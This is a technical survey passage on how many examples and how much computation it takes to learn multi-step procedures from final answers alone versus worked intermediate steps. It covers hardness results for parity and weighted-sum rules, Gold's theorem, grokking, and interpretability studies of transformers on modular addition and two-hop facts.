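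A class of rules with finite VC dimension can still be hard to learn when the hidden chain is long. Joshi and colleagues prove this with rules that resemble passwords. In the simplest case, each rule has its own secret string of T bits, and the possible inputs are the numbers 1 to T. Given input i, the rule writes its secret bit by bit for T − 1 steps, then writes bit i of the secret at the last step. If the string it is reading departs from its secret, it writes 0.

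With T = 100, one worked example reveals 99 of the 100 bits, while a final answer alone reveals one. A learner that has seen fewer than 50 answers knows nothing about more than half of the inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, it will get about half of the unseen ones wrong, for an overall error of 25% or more. The number of examples must therefore grow in proportion to T. Yet the VC dimension of a single step is only 1. A rule can write a 1 only on a string that matches its secret so far, so writing a 1 on one string largely determines what it writes on others.

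The password rules don't contradict the bound for Turing machines. There are 2^T password rules, so ln|F| grows with T, whereas a 10-state machine has 30 table entries however long it runs. The rules' Littlestone dimension also grows with T, since a questioner can ask for the T bits one at a time. Joshi and colleagues show that if the Littlestone dimension is finite and fixed, the number of answers-only examples needed grows no faster than log T.

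Linear growth in T is also the worst case when the VC dimension is finite. If the learner sees the intermediate steps, a rule's behaviour on m examples depends only on the mT strings that occur along the chains. If it sees only the answers, it must consider every way the hidden steps might continue each input, which gives up to about m · 2^T strings. A class of VC dimension d can behave in at most roughly N^d different ways on N strings, and the number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of this count. Joshi and colleagues therefore get a bound of order d · log T when the steps are visible and d · T when they are hidden.

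Joshi and colleagues also study a simpler kind of rule, which multiplies the last d bits by fixed weights, adds the results and writes 1 if the total reaches a threshold. The weights can be any real numbers, but they produce only finitely many different rules on d bits, and the logarithm of that number is of order d². Learning from answers alone therefore never takes more than on the order of d² examples, however long the chain. When the paper appeared, it was not known whether learning these rules from answers alone takes more examples than learning them from worked examples.

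### The possible rates of growth

Joshi and colleagues left a wide gap between the classes for which T hardly matters and those for which the number of examples grows in proportion to T. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, show that almost any growth rate in between is possible. For any rate r(T) that never decreases and satisfies r(T₁ + T₂) ≤ r(T₁) + r(T₂), they construct a class of rules whose T-step answers have a VC dimension between r(T) and 2r(T). This dimension determines the number of answers-only examples needed, up to a constant factor. Possible rates include log T, √T and T itself. If the number of examples grows like √T, 10,000 hidden steps require about ten times as many examples as 100 steps.

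Hanneke and colleagues prove that no single number like the VC dimension can both be finite for exactly those classes whose growth is slower than linear and give a bound on that growth. They also offer a new measure, based on how richly the possible chains branch from one input, that guarantees logarithmic growth for more classes than the Littlestone dimension does.

With the working shown, they remove T from the bound altogether, provided that the VC dimension of the base class is finite:

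| What is fixed as T grows | Examples needed, answers only | Examples needed, working shown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | no growth with T | no growth with T |
| Littlestone dimension | at most logarithmic | no growth with T |
| VC dimension d | anything up to order d · T | no growth with T |

This changes less in practice than the table suggests, because log T was already small. The constant in the new bound is roughly d · d\*, where d\* is the VC dimension of the class after rules and inputs swap roles. For many natural classes d\* is about as large as d, but it can be as large as 2^(d+1), or 2,048 when d is 10. The base-2 logarithm of a trillion steps is about 40, so the older bound could well be smaller for any realistic chain. Hanneke and colleagues remove the extra factor for some families, including the weighted sums above. Their theorem matters mainly because it implies that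 when a class of finite VC dimension needs more examples for longer chains, the whole increase comes from hiding the intermediate steps.

### How many answers a worked example is worth

For a finite class, the bound of Joshi and colleagues is the same whether or not the learner sees the intermediate steps, so it can't fully capture the value of seeing them. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, trace the problem to the method of proof. Joshi and colleagues bound the probability of any error in the chain, which also bounds the probability of a wrong answer because the answer is part of the chain. This doesn't account for how quickly a learner can use the intermediate steps to reject a rule whose answers are only occasionally wrong.

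To measure this, Altabaa and colleagues consider every rule h in the class whose answers differ from the true ones on more than a fraction ε of inputs. For each, they take the probability that h agrees with the true rule on both the working and the answer for a random input. The chain-of-thought information is the negative logarithm of this probability for the rule that is hardest to tell from the true one:

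I(ε) = min over such h of −ln P(h has the same working and the same answer)

(For infinite classes, the minimum becomes a limit.) Then (ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε) worked examples suffice, with I(ε) replacing ε.

Suppose the only serious rival to the true rule gives a different answer on slightly more than 1% of inputs but has different working on half of them. An answers-only example exposes the rival about once in a hundred tries, and a worked example exposes it half the time. I(0.01) is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, so one worked example is as informative as about 69 answers-only examples. If the rival's working differed only where its answer did, the working would add nothing. Altabaa and colleagues also prove that with fewer than ln(1/δ) / I(ε) worked examples, there is a probability of at least δ that a rule with error ε or more remains indistinguishable from the true one.

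In simulations, Altabaa and colleagues compared this measure with the number of examples learners needed. They used classes small enough to compute everything exactly, so the results reflect the data and not the difficulty of training. One class consisted of weighted sums over the last eight bits, with weights of −1, 0 or 1, applied 16 times. The measure predicted that a worked example would be worth about six answers, and in the simulation it was worth about five. Another class consisted of finite automata that accept or reject a string, with the sequence of states as the working. For this class, the predicted gain was about 600, and the measured gains were between 100 and 1,000.

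The transformer that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on the counter gained much less, about a factor of seven. But the two comparisons differ in their outputs as well as their learners. The counter outputs its final state, while the automata output only yes or no, so each of their outputs carries less information about the intermediate states.

Working shown in the examples can also mislead a learner. Suppose some rule in the class gives all the right answers, but the working comes from a procedure outside the class. A learner that must match the working then has no guarantee, although it could have learned from the answers alone. The theorems in favour of showing the working assume that the class contains a rule that matches all of it.

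### Procedures with equal answers

The chain-of-thought information leaves out rules that give the right answers by different steps. This is reasonable if only the answers matter, but it lets a learner satisfy every bound given so far without having learned the original procedure.

Joshi and colleagues describe an extreme case. Each rule has its own list of bits, one for every input. In the first step it writes its bit for the given input, and in the second step it always writes 0. When T = 2, the answer is therefore always 0. The learner can predict it perfectly before seeing any examples, but couldn't learn anything about the list even from infinitely many answers. If the answer were read after the first step instead, the learner would see one bit of the list in each example.

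The Turing machines contain many such duplicates. A machine's starting state is fixed, but the names of the other nine states are arbitrary. If a machine uses all ten, renaming the nine gives 9! = 362,880 different tables that do the same thing on every input. These are all the same procedure in any ordinary sense. Other duplicates are different procedures, like the counter's different routes to the same remainder. A learner's preference among these must come from something other than the answers, such as a restriction on the class, a preference for short programs or a tendency in how training adjusts the network.

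Showing intermediate steps distinguishes procedures that give the same answers, but it creates a problem when the examples come from several sources, because they may follow different procedures. Textbooks, for instance, may solve the same equation using different steps. Joshi and colleagues leave open how much worked examples help when they come from a mixture of procedures that give the same answers.

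A record of what a machine does, without its internal states, gives a learner more information than answers alone but less than the full working. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks on such records. An expert machine moves over a grid of symbols, and the learner sees each symbol the machine reads or writes and each move it makes. A network trained on 25 records of binary addition, with numbers of at most three digits, learned to add numbers of up to 5,000 digits, the longest the researchers tested. They then extracted discrete machines from their trained networks and proved that these behave exactly like the expert machines.

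### Gold's theorem on learning functions

Papazov and colleagues justify these richer records with a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. They argue it implies that input-output examples can't identify every computable function, even if the learner chooses the inputs. Examples can still determine some computations, since 25,500 of them suffice for a 10-state machine.

The theorem concerns functions computed by some program that halts on every input. The learner, which must itself be a program, receives the function's value on one input after another, eventually covering every input. After each example, it guesses a program. It identifies the function in the limit if its guess eventually stops changing and the final program gives the right output on every input. The learner doesn't have to detect when its guess has settled. Any program that computes the function is acceptable, so procedures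 with the same outputs count as the same. To identify a class of functions, the learner must identify every function in it.

Many infinite classes pass this test. Suppose a program can list the class as a series of programs that all halt on every input. The learner can then guess the first program on the list that agrees with all the examples so far. Each wrong program ahead of the right one eventually fails on some example, and once they have all failed, the learner never changes its guess. One such class contains everything a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. It includes addition, multiplication, sorting and every step-by-step automaton.

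No program can list the programs that always halt without either missing some of the functions they compute or including programs that don't halt. A learner therefore can't work by going down such a list, and a separate short argument rules out cleverer learners too.

Suppose a learner is said to identify all computable functions from the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on to the values 0 and 1. An opponent chooses the function's values one stage at a time. After the opponent has fixed some of them, the learner's current guess is program p. If all the remaining values were 0, the learner would have to settle on a program for that function, and if they were all 1, on a program for a different function. Since p can't compute both functions, a long enough run of 0s or of 1s will make the learner abandon p. The opponent finds such a run by simulating the learner, adds it to the values and repeats the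 process with the learner's new guess.

The learner never stops changing its guess on the resulting function. This function is computable because the learner and the opponent's search are both programs, so the learner fails on a function it was supposed to identify.

So the claim of Papazov and colleagues is correct for the class of all computable functions, but it gives little reason to think that answers are insufficient for any particular task. Two different functions differ on at least one input, so a complete list of inputs and outputs always determines the function. The theorem holds because the learner's computing power is limited. A hypothetical learner that could tell which programs always halt could search through those programs in order and identify every computable function from the same examples.

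The theorem also depends on the size of the class, and it doesn't apply to addition or multiplication, two of the tasks that Papazov and colleagues study. A computable learner can identify both from answers alone by going down a list of candidates. Their third task, a machine that can run any other Turing machine, uses 15 states and nine symbols, and only finitely many machines have that size. If networks trained on sums and their answers fail on longer sums, the cause must be in the network or the training.

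Recording the machine's actions removes Gold's obstacle, because a learner can compare a candidate with the record step by step and never has to wait for a program that may not halt. But Papazov and colleagues note that going through the candidates takes time exponential in the size of the expert machine. They also cite a proof that, when the inputs are restricted, no method can learn every such machine from a polynomial number of records of polynomial length.

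The bound for Turing machines and Gold's theorem differ in almost every assumption:

| | Bound for 10-state machines | Gold's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | at most 60³⁰ machines, all read after T steps | every function that an always-halting program computes |
| Success | right on 99% of inputs from the training source, with 99% confidence | right on every input |
| Time of success | after about 25,500 examples | at some point that nobody can name in advance |
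| Learner | any method that finds a matching machine, at any cost | must be a program |

If T is fixed, the learner can run any candidate for T steps and check the result, so it never has to decide whether a program halts. Fixing the number of states keeps ln|F| finite. If the class contains all computable functions, it can produce every pattern of answers on any finite set of inputs, so its VC dimension is infinite. Then no number of examples set in advance guarantees 99% accuracy for every source of inputs, even if the learner has unlimited computing power.

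The learner doesn't have to know T exactly. If it knows only that every example stops after the same number of steps, at most a million, it can treat each pair of machine and stopping time as a separate candidate. This multiplies the number of candidates by a million, but for the 10-state machines it adds only about 2,800 examples to the 25,500.

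## Why the procedure is hard to find from answers alone

The bound of about 25,500 answers for a 10-state Turing machine assumes that the learner can find a table matching all of them. Finding the table is little more than copying when the examples include the intermediate steps, but no known method can find it from answers alone in reasonable time for machines in general. There are good reasons to think that no such method exists.

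### Two ways to search for a table

The counter from the first section shows the difference on a small scale. It starts in state 0, reads 1 and moves to state 1, which gives the learner one entry of the table. The next step gives the entry for state 1 and symbol 2. After eight steps, the learner has five of the nine entries, because the other three steps repeat entries it already had. The final answer alone rules out more than half of the 19,683 possible tables but doesn't determine any entry.

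Joshi and colleagues describe the same kind of copying for Turing machines. Each line of the working records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and its move. To match the line to an entry in the machine's table, the learner also needs the symbol the machine had just read. It adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's position on the tape, then looks up the last symbol written there. This bookkeeping is the same for every machine, so the learner can do it without knowing the table. It then copies the line into the right entry. Entries that don't come up in the examples can take any value.

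With answers only, the learner can still test a complete table by running it for T steps on every training input. But the learner can't tell from a failed test which of the 30 entries are wrong. One wrong entry can change every step after the machine first uses it, so a table with 29 correct entries may do no better than a random one.

Trying all the tables one by one would take far too long, but a cleverer method might still be fast. Ruling that out requires an argument that covers every possible learner.

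### A hardness theorem that covers every fast learner

Joshi and colleagues give such an argument for a simpler kind of rule from the previous section, the weighted sum of the last d bits. A modest number of answers is enough for these rules, so the theorem concerns only the time needed to find a good predictor from those answers.

It rests on an assumption about threshold circuits, in which every gate computes a weighted sum of this kind. The assumption is that, for some fixed depth and some size that grows polynomially with the number of inputs, no polynomial-time learner can learn all such circuits from inputs and outputs, even one that only aims to beat a coin toss by a fixed margin.

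Nobody has proved the assumption, but it follows from others that cryptography relies on, such as the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption. The connection goes back to Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant. Anyone with a public key can make training examples by encrypting their own messages and pairing each ciphertext with its message. If a shallow circuit can decrypt the messages, a learner that could predict the circuit's output from such pairs could read other people's messages.

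The rest of the proof turns any threshold circuit into a weighted sum that a process applies repeatedly. Joshi and colleagues put a 1 and a long row of 0s in front of the circuit's input. The process then writes the output of one gate after another at scheduled steps, with 0s in between, and finishes with the circuit's answer. The leading 1 works as a clock, because each new bit moves it one place further back and it is multiplied by a different weight at every step. At most steps this weight is a large negative number, which forces the process to write 0. At the scheduled steps the weight is zero, and the weights of the next gate line up with the bits it needs.

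Preparing the input this way doesn't require knowing the circuit, so anyone with examples of a circuit can convert them into answers-only examples of a repeated weighted sum. A fast learner for the weighted sums would also learn circuits fast, which the assumption rules out. The conclusion applies to every polynomial-time method, including gradient descent on a network of any polynomial size, and it holds even if the learner may output a predictor that isn't a repeated weighted sum.

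The same rules are easy to learn when the learner sees every intermediate bit. Suppose a rule reads the last three bits, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and a threshold c. If it reads 1, 0, 1 and writes 1, then w₁ + w₃ ≥ c. The last three bits are now 0, 1, 1, and if the rule writes 0 next, then w₂ + w₃ < c. Each written bit adds one inequality, so m examples of T steps give mT inequalities. Linear programming finds weights that satisfy all of them in polynomial time. With answers only, the learner knows the last bit but not the bits the rule read before writing it. Those bits depend on the unknown weights, so the learner can't write down the inequalities.

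### Weaker assumptions and shorter chains

The original construction needs very long chains for deep circuits. For a circuit with 10 inputs and 10 gates, the bound on the number of steps is 1,584 at depth 2 and about 228,000 at depth 4. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) removes the dependence on depth, so the number of steps grows only with the square of the number of gates.

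A repeated weighted sum has only one weight for each distance back in the string, so two connections between gates that span the same distance have to share a weight. Magen and colleagues avoid this problem with Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose differences are all distinct. The numbers 0, 1, 4 and 6 form one, with differences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

Because this construction handles deep circuits, proving that learning from answers is hard now requires assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The same construction lets a very simple rule, a repeated weighted sum, imitate any polynomial-time Turing machine. A learner can still find the weights in polynomial time from complete working, but learning the rule from answers alone is intractable if one-way functions exist.

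The chains don't have to be long for learning to be hard. Under a stronger assumption, about problems on lattices, *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) shows hardness for chains whose length grows only slightly faster than log d · log log d.

The same paper addresses the earlier case of worked examples from several sources that reach the same answers by different steps. Two sources are enough to make learning intractable, even if every example is labelled with its source. The learner can fit a rule to each source, but each rule is reliable only on the kind of input its source contributed, and it may be computationally hard to tell which kind a new input is. A small set of examples from one source can avoid this problem where a much larger unsorted mixture may not.

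All these results describe what happens as d grows, so they don't give a size at which learning from answers becomes impractical.

### Twelve hidden bits

Parity is a small example of this difficulty. Suppose the input is 25 random bits, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones among 12 particular positions is odd. The learner doesn't know which 12 positions matter, and there are 5,200,300 possible sets.

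Accuracy doesn't show a learner which changes to a rough guess are improvements. A guess with 11 correct positions and one wrong one shares 11 bits with the true set, so the two parities agree exactly when the two remaining bits are equal, which happens on half of all inputs. A guess with no correct positions also agrees with the truth half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) state in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that every wrong set is uncorrelated with the target, so a learner can't tell from its accuracy which of its positions are right until all of them are.

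The difficulty would disappear if the examples included the working, which is the running parity after each input bit. When a bit is 1, its position belongs to the set if the running parity changes and doesn't if the parity stays the same. Each random example has a 1 in about half of the positions, so it settles about half of them. Twelve worked examples therefore identify the whole set with more than 99% probability.

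### Why gradients carry almost no signal

Learners in Kearns's statistical query model work with averages and never see individual examples. A learner names a quantity, such as how often bit 3 equals the answer, and receives its average over all inputs, with some error.

Averages reveal little about parity. If bits and answers are written as +1 and −1, the correlation between a parity and any function g of the input with values between −1 and 1 is the average of their product. The squares of g's correlations with all possible parities add up to at most 1, so at most 100 of the 5.2 million sets can have parities whose correlation with g is 0.1 or more in either direction. If the averages are accurate only to within 0.1, the learner may receive 0 for all the others. Each query then eliminates at most 100 candidates, and narrowing them down to one takes about 52,000 queries.

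Barak and colleagues explain that, in general, the number of such queries grows at least as fast as nᵏ for a fixed number k of hidden positions among n. Only about k log n examples contain enough information to identify the set.

Gradient descent has much the same limitation. Each component of the gradient is an average over training examples, and the part that depends on the hidden set is a correlation of this kind. Because the squares of these correlations add up to at most 1, the typical correlation over 5.2 million candidates is at most 1/√5,200,300, or about 0.0004. In a batch of 1,000 examples, chance produces fluctuations of about 0.03, some 70 times larger. The gradient is therefore nearly the same for most hidden sets. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made a similar argument that gradient-based methods struggle to learn parities.

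Larger batches reduce the fluctuations, but detecting a correlation of 0.0004 takes around five million examples, about as many as there are candidate sets.

### Clean answers and noisy ones

A learner that looks at individual examples can do far better if every answer is correct, because each example then gives a linear equation modulo 2. Suppose there are three positions, and let sᵢ be 1 if position i is in the set and 0 otherwise. If the input 110 has the answer 1, then s₁ + s₂ = 1. Similarly, 011 with the answer 1 gives s₂ + s₃ = 1, and 111 with the answer 0 gives s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the set consists of positions 1 and 3.

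For 25 positions, 25 independent equations determine the set, and a computer can solve them almost instantly by Gaussian elimination, the usual method for linear equations. The difficulty of noiseless parity therefore comes from learners' reliance on averages.

The method fails if some answers are wrong. With 5% of answers flipped, the chance that 25 equations are all correct is about 28%, so a learner could try several batches. With 1,000 positions, the chance is about 5 × 10⁻²³. Barak and colleagues report the belief that any method for learning a sparse parity from noisy answers needs a number of steps that grows like n to a power proportional to k, even at very low noise. Michael Alekhnovich first stated this explicitly in 2003, and several encryption schemes depend on it, but it remains a conjecture. It does not rule out solving the 25-bit case, where a computer can check all 5.2 million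 sets.

*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) extends the argument to random processes, such as a language model sampling its next token. At each step, the process uses a weighted sum of the last d bits to set the probability of writing a 1. A learner given every written bit can learn in polynomial time to predict the probability of the final bit. If noisy parity is hard, no polynomial-time learner can do so from inputs and final bits alone, even when the chains are no longer than d.

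### Slow progress behind a flat loss

Networks do learn small parities from answers alone. Barak and colleagues trained two-layer networks, a simplified transformer and several unusual designs on inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two, three or four relevant positions. With at least one of the learning rates tried, every combination reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the random starts. The transformer needed batches of 16 or more to do this.

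For most designs, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then rose abruptly. Even so, training did not seem to be a random search for the answer. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million short trials. How long a network took also depended mostly on its starting weights and hardly on which examples it received.

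They explain the delay with a signal in the gradient that is small but not zero. In their simplest example, a single artificial neuron starts with all its weights equal to 1. The gradient for each weight then depends on how strongly a majority vote of the input bits correlates with a certain parity. For a relevant position, this is the parity of the other k − 1 relevant bits. For an irrelevant position, it is the parity of k + 1 bits. Majority votes correlate more strongly with the smaller parity, so training pushes the relevant weights slightly harder. The standard formula for majority votes gives these sizes for 25 input bits:

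| Relevant positions | Gradient for a relevant weight | Gradient for an irrelevant weight | Examples needed to see the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0035 | 0.0005 | on the order of 100,000 |
| 12 | 0.000033 | 0.000028 | on the order of 40 billion |

Training adds up these small pushes over many steps. Barak and colleagues saw this by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which grew steadily while the loss stayed flat. They also proved that an idealised network has an error of at least 49% for nearly all of its training. A flat loss is therefore poor evidence that a network isn't learning.

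This doesn't help with 12 hidden bits, because reading the signal at this starting point takes thousands of times more examples than there are sets to try (second row of the table). Barak and colleagues tested at most four relevant positions, and they found that training times grew faster than their formula predicted on longer inputs. Their proof for ordinary two-layer networks requires special starting weights and very large batches, although small batches worked in practice.

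### What transformers add to the problem

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) finds that a transformer learning parity needs a polynomial number of examples if they include the intermediate steps and an exponential number if they don't, even when the network is large enough to represent the solution. Gaussian elimination needs only about as many noise-free examples as there are input bits, so the exponential number must come from how the transformer learns.

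The proposed explanation is that the working breaks one dependence on many bits into a series of simple ones. To write the next running parity, the transformer only has to find one relevant input bit, which attention can learn to do, and combine it with the value it has just written. The analysis covers parity alone and assumes that each step depends on exactly one earlier token, so it doesn't establish the same gap for steps that combine several earlier results.

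*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) proposes a measure called the globality degree, which applies beyond parity. It is roughly the number of input tokens a learner must consider together to get any useful information about the answer beyond what the overall token counts provide. In the parity problem, any 11 of the 25 bits give no information about the answer. The paper argues that transformers trained from scratch face a barrier to learning tasks with a high globality degree, even when they have enough layers to compute them.

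Giving a transformer a scratchpad doesn't remove the barrier if the training examples don't show what to write there. Examples with suitable steps can overcome it by splitting the task into parts that each depend on few tokens, but networks trained on them may do badly on inputs unlike those in training. The result applies to networks that start from random weights, so it leaves open what a language model can learn from answers after pretraining on text full of worked solutions.

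### Hard cases and ordinary tasks

A theorem about the hardest rules in a class may have little bearing on sums, programs or school problems. Some of the circuits behind the theorem decrypt messages, and people design ciphers so that nobody can work out the key from examples. The theorem would still be true if a fast learner could learn every rule anyone wanted to learn and failed only on ciphers.

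In the parity problem, every set of 12 positions is as hard to find as any other, by symmetry, so the difficulty doesn't come from an unusually awkward rule. But it does depend on the inputs. Suppose each bit is 1 only 10% of the time. The answer is then 1 in about 46% of cases when a given relevant bit is 0, and in about 54% of cases when that bit is 1. Irrelevant bits don't affect how often the answer is 1, so a learner can find the relevant positions one at a time from several thousand answers. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently from suitable inputs.

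Many ordinary tasks also have answers that a network can get partly right. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added, so a network can learn to predict it before learning anything about carrying. Each further digit it gets right lowers the loss. Zaremba and Sutskever's network, which answered 48009 when the correct answer was 48369, had evidently made progress of this kind. A parity, by contrast, has only one bit of output and no easier part to learn first.

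Even rich real-world tasks can be learned from answers alone. Magen and colleagues trained a single repeated neuron to copy a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, on a standard collection of small photographs. They showed the neuron the classifier's internal activations as intermediate steps, and it agreed with the classifier on about 99% of test images. This is evidence that showing intermediate steps is useful outside toy problems, but image classifiers normally learn from pictures and labels alone.

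Nobody knows how many natural tasks contain something like a hidden parity. Barak and colleagues raise the question for language and for writing programs, where a model may have to find a combination of features that are useless individually. Their experiments suggest that gradient descent can find small combinations given enough time, but a learner probably needs some other source of information to find large ones.

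That source may not need to be complete. Joshi and colleagues ask how few worked examples would make learning tractable for a learner that also has unlimited answers. For the 12 hidden bits, a dozen worked examples are enough without additional answers. They leave the minimum for repeated weighted sums as an open question.

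## What networks trained on answers alone have learned

Some networks trained only on inputs and answers learn a procedure that nobody showed them, and researchers have reverse-engineered a few of these procedures. On other tasks, including multiplying four-digit numbers, the same kind of training can fail almost completely, even in networks with enough capacity to do the computation.

### Addition around a circle

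Modular addition is a single update of the counter from the first section, usually with a much larger modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, 8 hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. A modulus of 100 gives 10,000 possible addition problems, so researchers can train a network on only the answers to some of them and test it on the rest.

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described how small networks learn arithmetic tables like this one. A network soon answers every training example correctly but does badly on the rest of the table, as if it had memorised the answers. If training continues long past this point, accuracy on the unseen examples rises abruptly. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

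Neel Nanda and colleagues later examined a transformer that had learned modular addition and found that it calculated with sines and cosines. The method places each number at an angle on a circle. With modulus 12, the number 7 sits at 210° and 8 at 240°. The angles add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is where 3 sits. A network that stores the sines and cosines of the two angles, x and y, can add the angles by multiplying these values:

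cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The network can then score every candidate answer, at angle z, by cos(x + y − z). The right answer scores 1 and all others score less. But with a modulus of 100, the candidate next to the right one is only 3.6° away and scores 0.998. Multiplying all the angles by 7, for example, puts that candidate 25.2° away and lowers its score to 0.905. Adding the scores for several such multiples makes the right answer stand out.

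The network had learned the right function by a different procedure from school arithmetic, which would add the numbers and then subtract the modulus if the total is too large. The network's procedure needs no subtraction because a full turn around the circle returns to the same point.

But one addition is a very short computation, so this success is little evidence that networks can learn long hidden chains. Sines and cosines also vary smoothly, which makes the method hard to distinguish from interpolation, where a network estimates a new answer from similar examples. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) mentions this criticism as a reason to study a rule that gives similar inputs opposite answers.

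### Two facts after very long training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found the same delay on a task with two dependent steps. They invented 2,000 entities and linked each to others through 20 relations, which gave 40,000 single facts. A two-step question names an entity and two relations, as in "What year was Barack's wife born?" The training example includes the question and the final answer but leaves out the wife, Michelle, whom they call the bridge entity.

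Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and on about 274,000 two-step questions, a little over a third of those possible. After 14,000 parameter updates, it got more than 99% of the training examples right, but its accuracy on unseen two-step questions had never exceeded 9.2%. They continued training, and after about 50 times as many updates, or more than 1,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen questions was almost perfect.

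During training, the network saw 5% of the facts only on their own, never as part of a two-step question. It scored zero on two-step questions built from these facts, even after two million updates. It could combine facts in new pairs if they had appeared in other two-step questions, but it hadn't learned a general rule for looking up one fact and then another.

The cause is the one the second section suggested for language models. The upper layers, which look up the second fact, have no copy of it, because nothing in training leads them to store a fact that no two-step question uses.

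Wang and colleagues suggest that the delay comes from a competition between memorising and computing. Memorising requires the network to store 274,000 two-step answers on top of the 40,000 facts, while computing the answers requires at most two copies of the facts. The network memorises first, but training includes weight decay, which shrinks the parameters and so favours the solution that needs less storage. Consistent with this, stronger weight decay made the switch to computing happen sooner.

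A larger share of two-step questions also helped. With 18 of them for every single fact, the network reached 96.7% on unseen questions before it had finished fitting the training set. At that ratio, though, the training set contained about 95% of all the two-step questions that could be formed from the unreserved facts.

Wang and colleagues hid the bridge entity in the two-step examples, but they also trained the network on each step separately, with examples such as "Barack's wife is Michelle." The network therefore needed the two-step answers only to learn how to combine the steps.

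The transformer did succeed on a second task, comparing an attribute of two entities, even with facts it had seen only individually. The two lookups in a comparison don't depend on each other.

### Evidence that a network computes its answer

Researchers usually judge what a network has learned by its accuracy on held-out inputs. High accuracy rules out a network that has only memorised its training examples, but how much more it shows depends on which inputs the researchers held out. Wang and colleagues' network scored nearly 100% on one held-out set and zero on another, so someone who had tested it only on the first might have concluded that it had learned a general rule.

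A network can also do well on held-out questions without using the bridge entity. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the two-fact task to a transformer that reuses the same parameters in every layer (a design covered in a later section). This network did learn to answer two-step questions about the reserved facts. They then trained another copy with extra questions in which the reserved facts came second. It also reached high accuracy after the familiar delay, but it didn't use the bridge entity to find the answers.

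The two copies differed once they had both learned 2,000 new facts. The copy without the bridge entity memorised them but couldn't combine them with old ones. The other could immediately use a new fact as the first step. When the new fact was the second step, that copy often found the right bridge entity but still gave the wrong answer.

Success on longer inputs is stronger evidence, but failure on them is ambiguous. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, trained several networks to carry out one step of binary multiplication at a time. A transformer predicted single steps with 100% accuracy during training, but got every product wrong when it had to repeat the step on numbers longer than those in training. Wei blames attention, whose weights change with the size of the input. Such a network has learned something right about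 the step, but what it learned fails when the step is repeated at a new size.

Researchers can also look for intermediate values inside the network. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, fitted to predict a value such as a running total. The logit lens turns internal states into tokens, as Brauer and colleagues did at the filler dots. Wang and colleagues used it to read the bridge entity in the fifth layer from the moment the network had fitted its training data. At that point the network was still answering mostly from memory, and the state that held the bridge entity had very little effect on the answer, so researchers may be able to read a value that the network doesn't use.

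A missing intermediate value doesn't show that the network isn't computing. A network that adds up the counter's inputs in pairs never holds most of the running states, and the network that added angles has no total from which to subtract the modulus. A probe finds only the values a researcher thought to look for, and only in a form the probe can read.

Researchers test whether the network uses a value by changing it. Wang and colleagues ran the network on a question and on a version with one word replaced. They copied a single internal state from the second run into the first and checked whether the answer changed. Over the long training, the state that held the bridge entity came to affect the answer strongly. This is much better evidence of a two-step computation than the fact that the bridge entity could be read from the state.

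This test also has limits. The copied state may carry other information along with the bridge entity. Wang and colleagues also counted any change in the answer, whereas a stricter test would count only changes to the answer that the inserted entity implies. If the answer doesn't change, the network may have used a second copy of the value stored elsewhere.

### A cellular automaton with one rule entry withheld

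A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once by the same local rule. In the rule Gray studied most closely, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones. The rule is a table of eight patterns, and Gray removed one of them from the training targets. Suppose it is 111, whose correct result is 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell, 011, 101 and 110, all give 0. A method that relies on similarity will therefore predict 0, and Gray proves that several standard methods do this.

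The withheld entry still leaves a trace in later rows:

| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 2 | 0 ? 0 (the middle three cells) |
| 3 | 1 (the middle cell) |

If the network fills in 1 for the question mark, the middle of row 2 is 010, which gives 1 in row 3. If it fills in 0, the middle is 000, which gives 0. The training data contain the correct value for that cell in row 3, so filling in the wrong value raises the loss.

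Gray used a two-layer transformer on rows of 101 cells. The model predicted four rows in succession, each from its own predicted probabilities for the row before, so that the error in row 3 could correct the guess in row 2. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs had recovered the withheld entry. Six of the eight patterns had failed in every run, so Gray retrained on those for 220 passes. Of these 60 runs, 47 succeeded, although pattern 111 succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs and pattern 000 in 3.

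On a more complex rule with 32 patterns, the network recovered eight withheld entries in all ten runs. When it predicted only one row at a time, it failed in all ten, with 63.1% accuracy on the withheld cells. Always guessing the most common value would have given 62.5%.

Gray then examined two networks that had recovered an entry perfectly. The correct value of the withheld cells could be read in every case after the second layer, but not after the first. Disabling either layer removed most or all of the accuracy. These networks evidently compute the rule for a pattern whose result they never saw.

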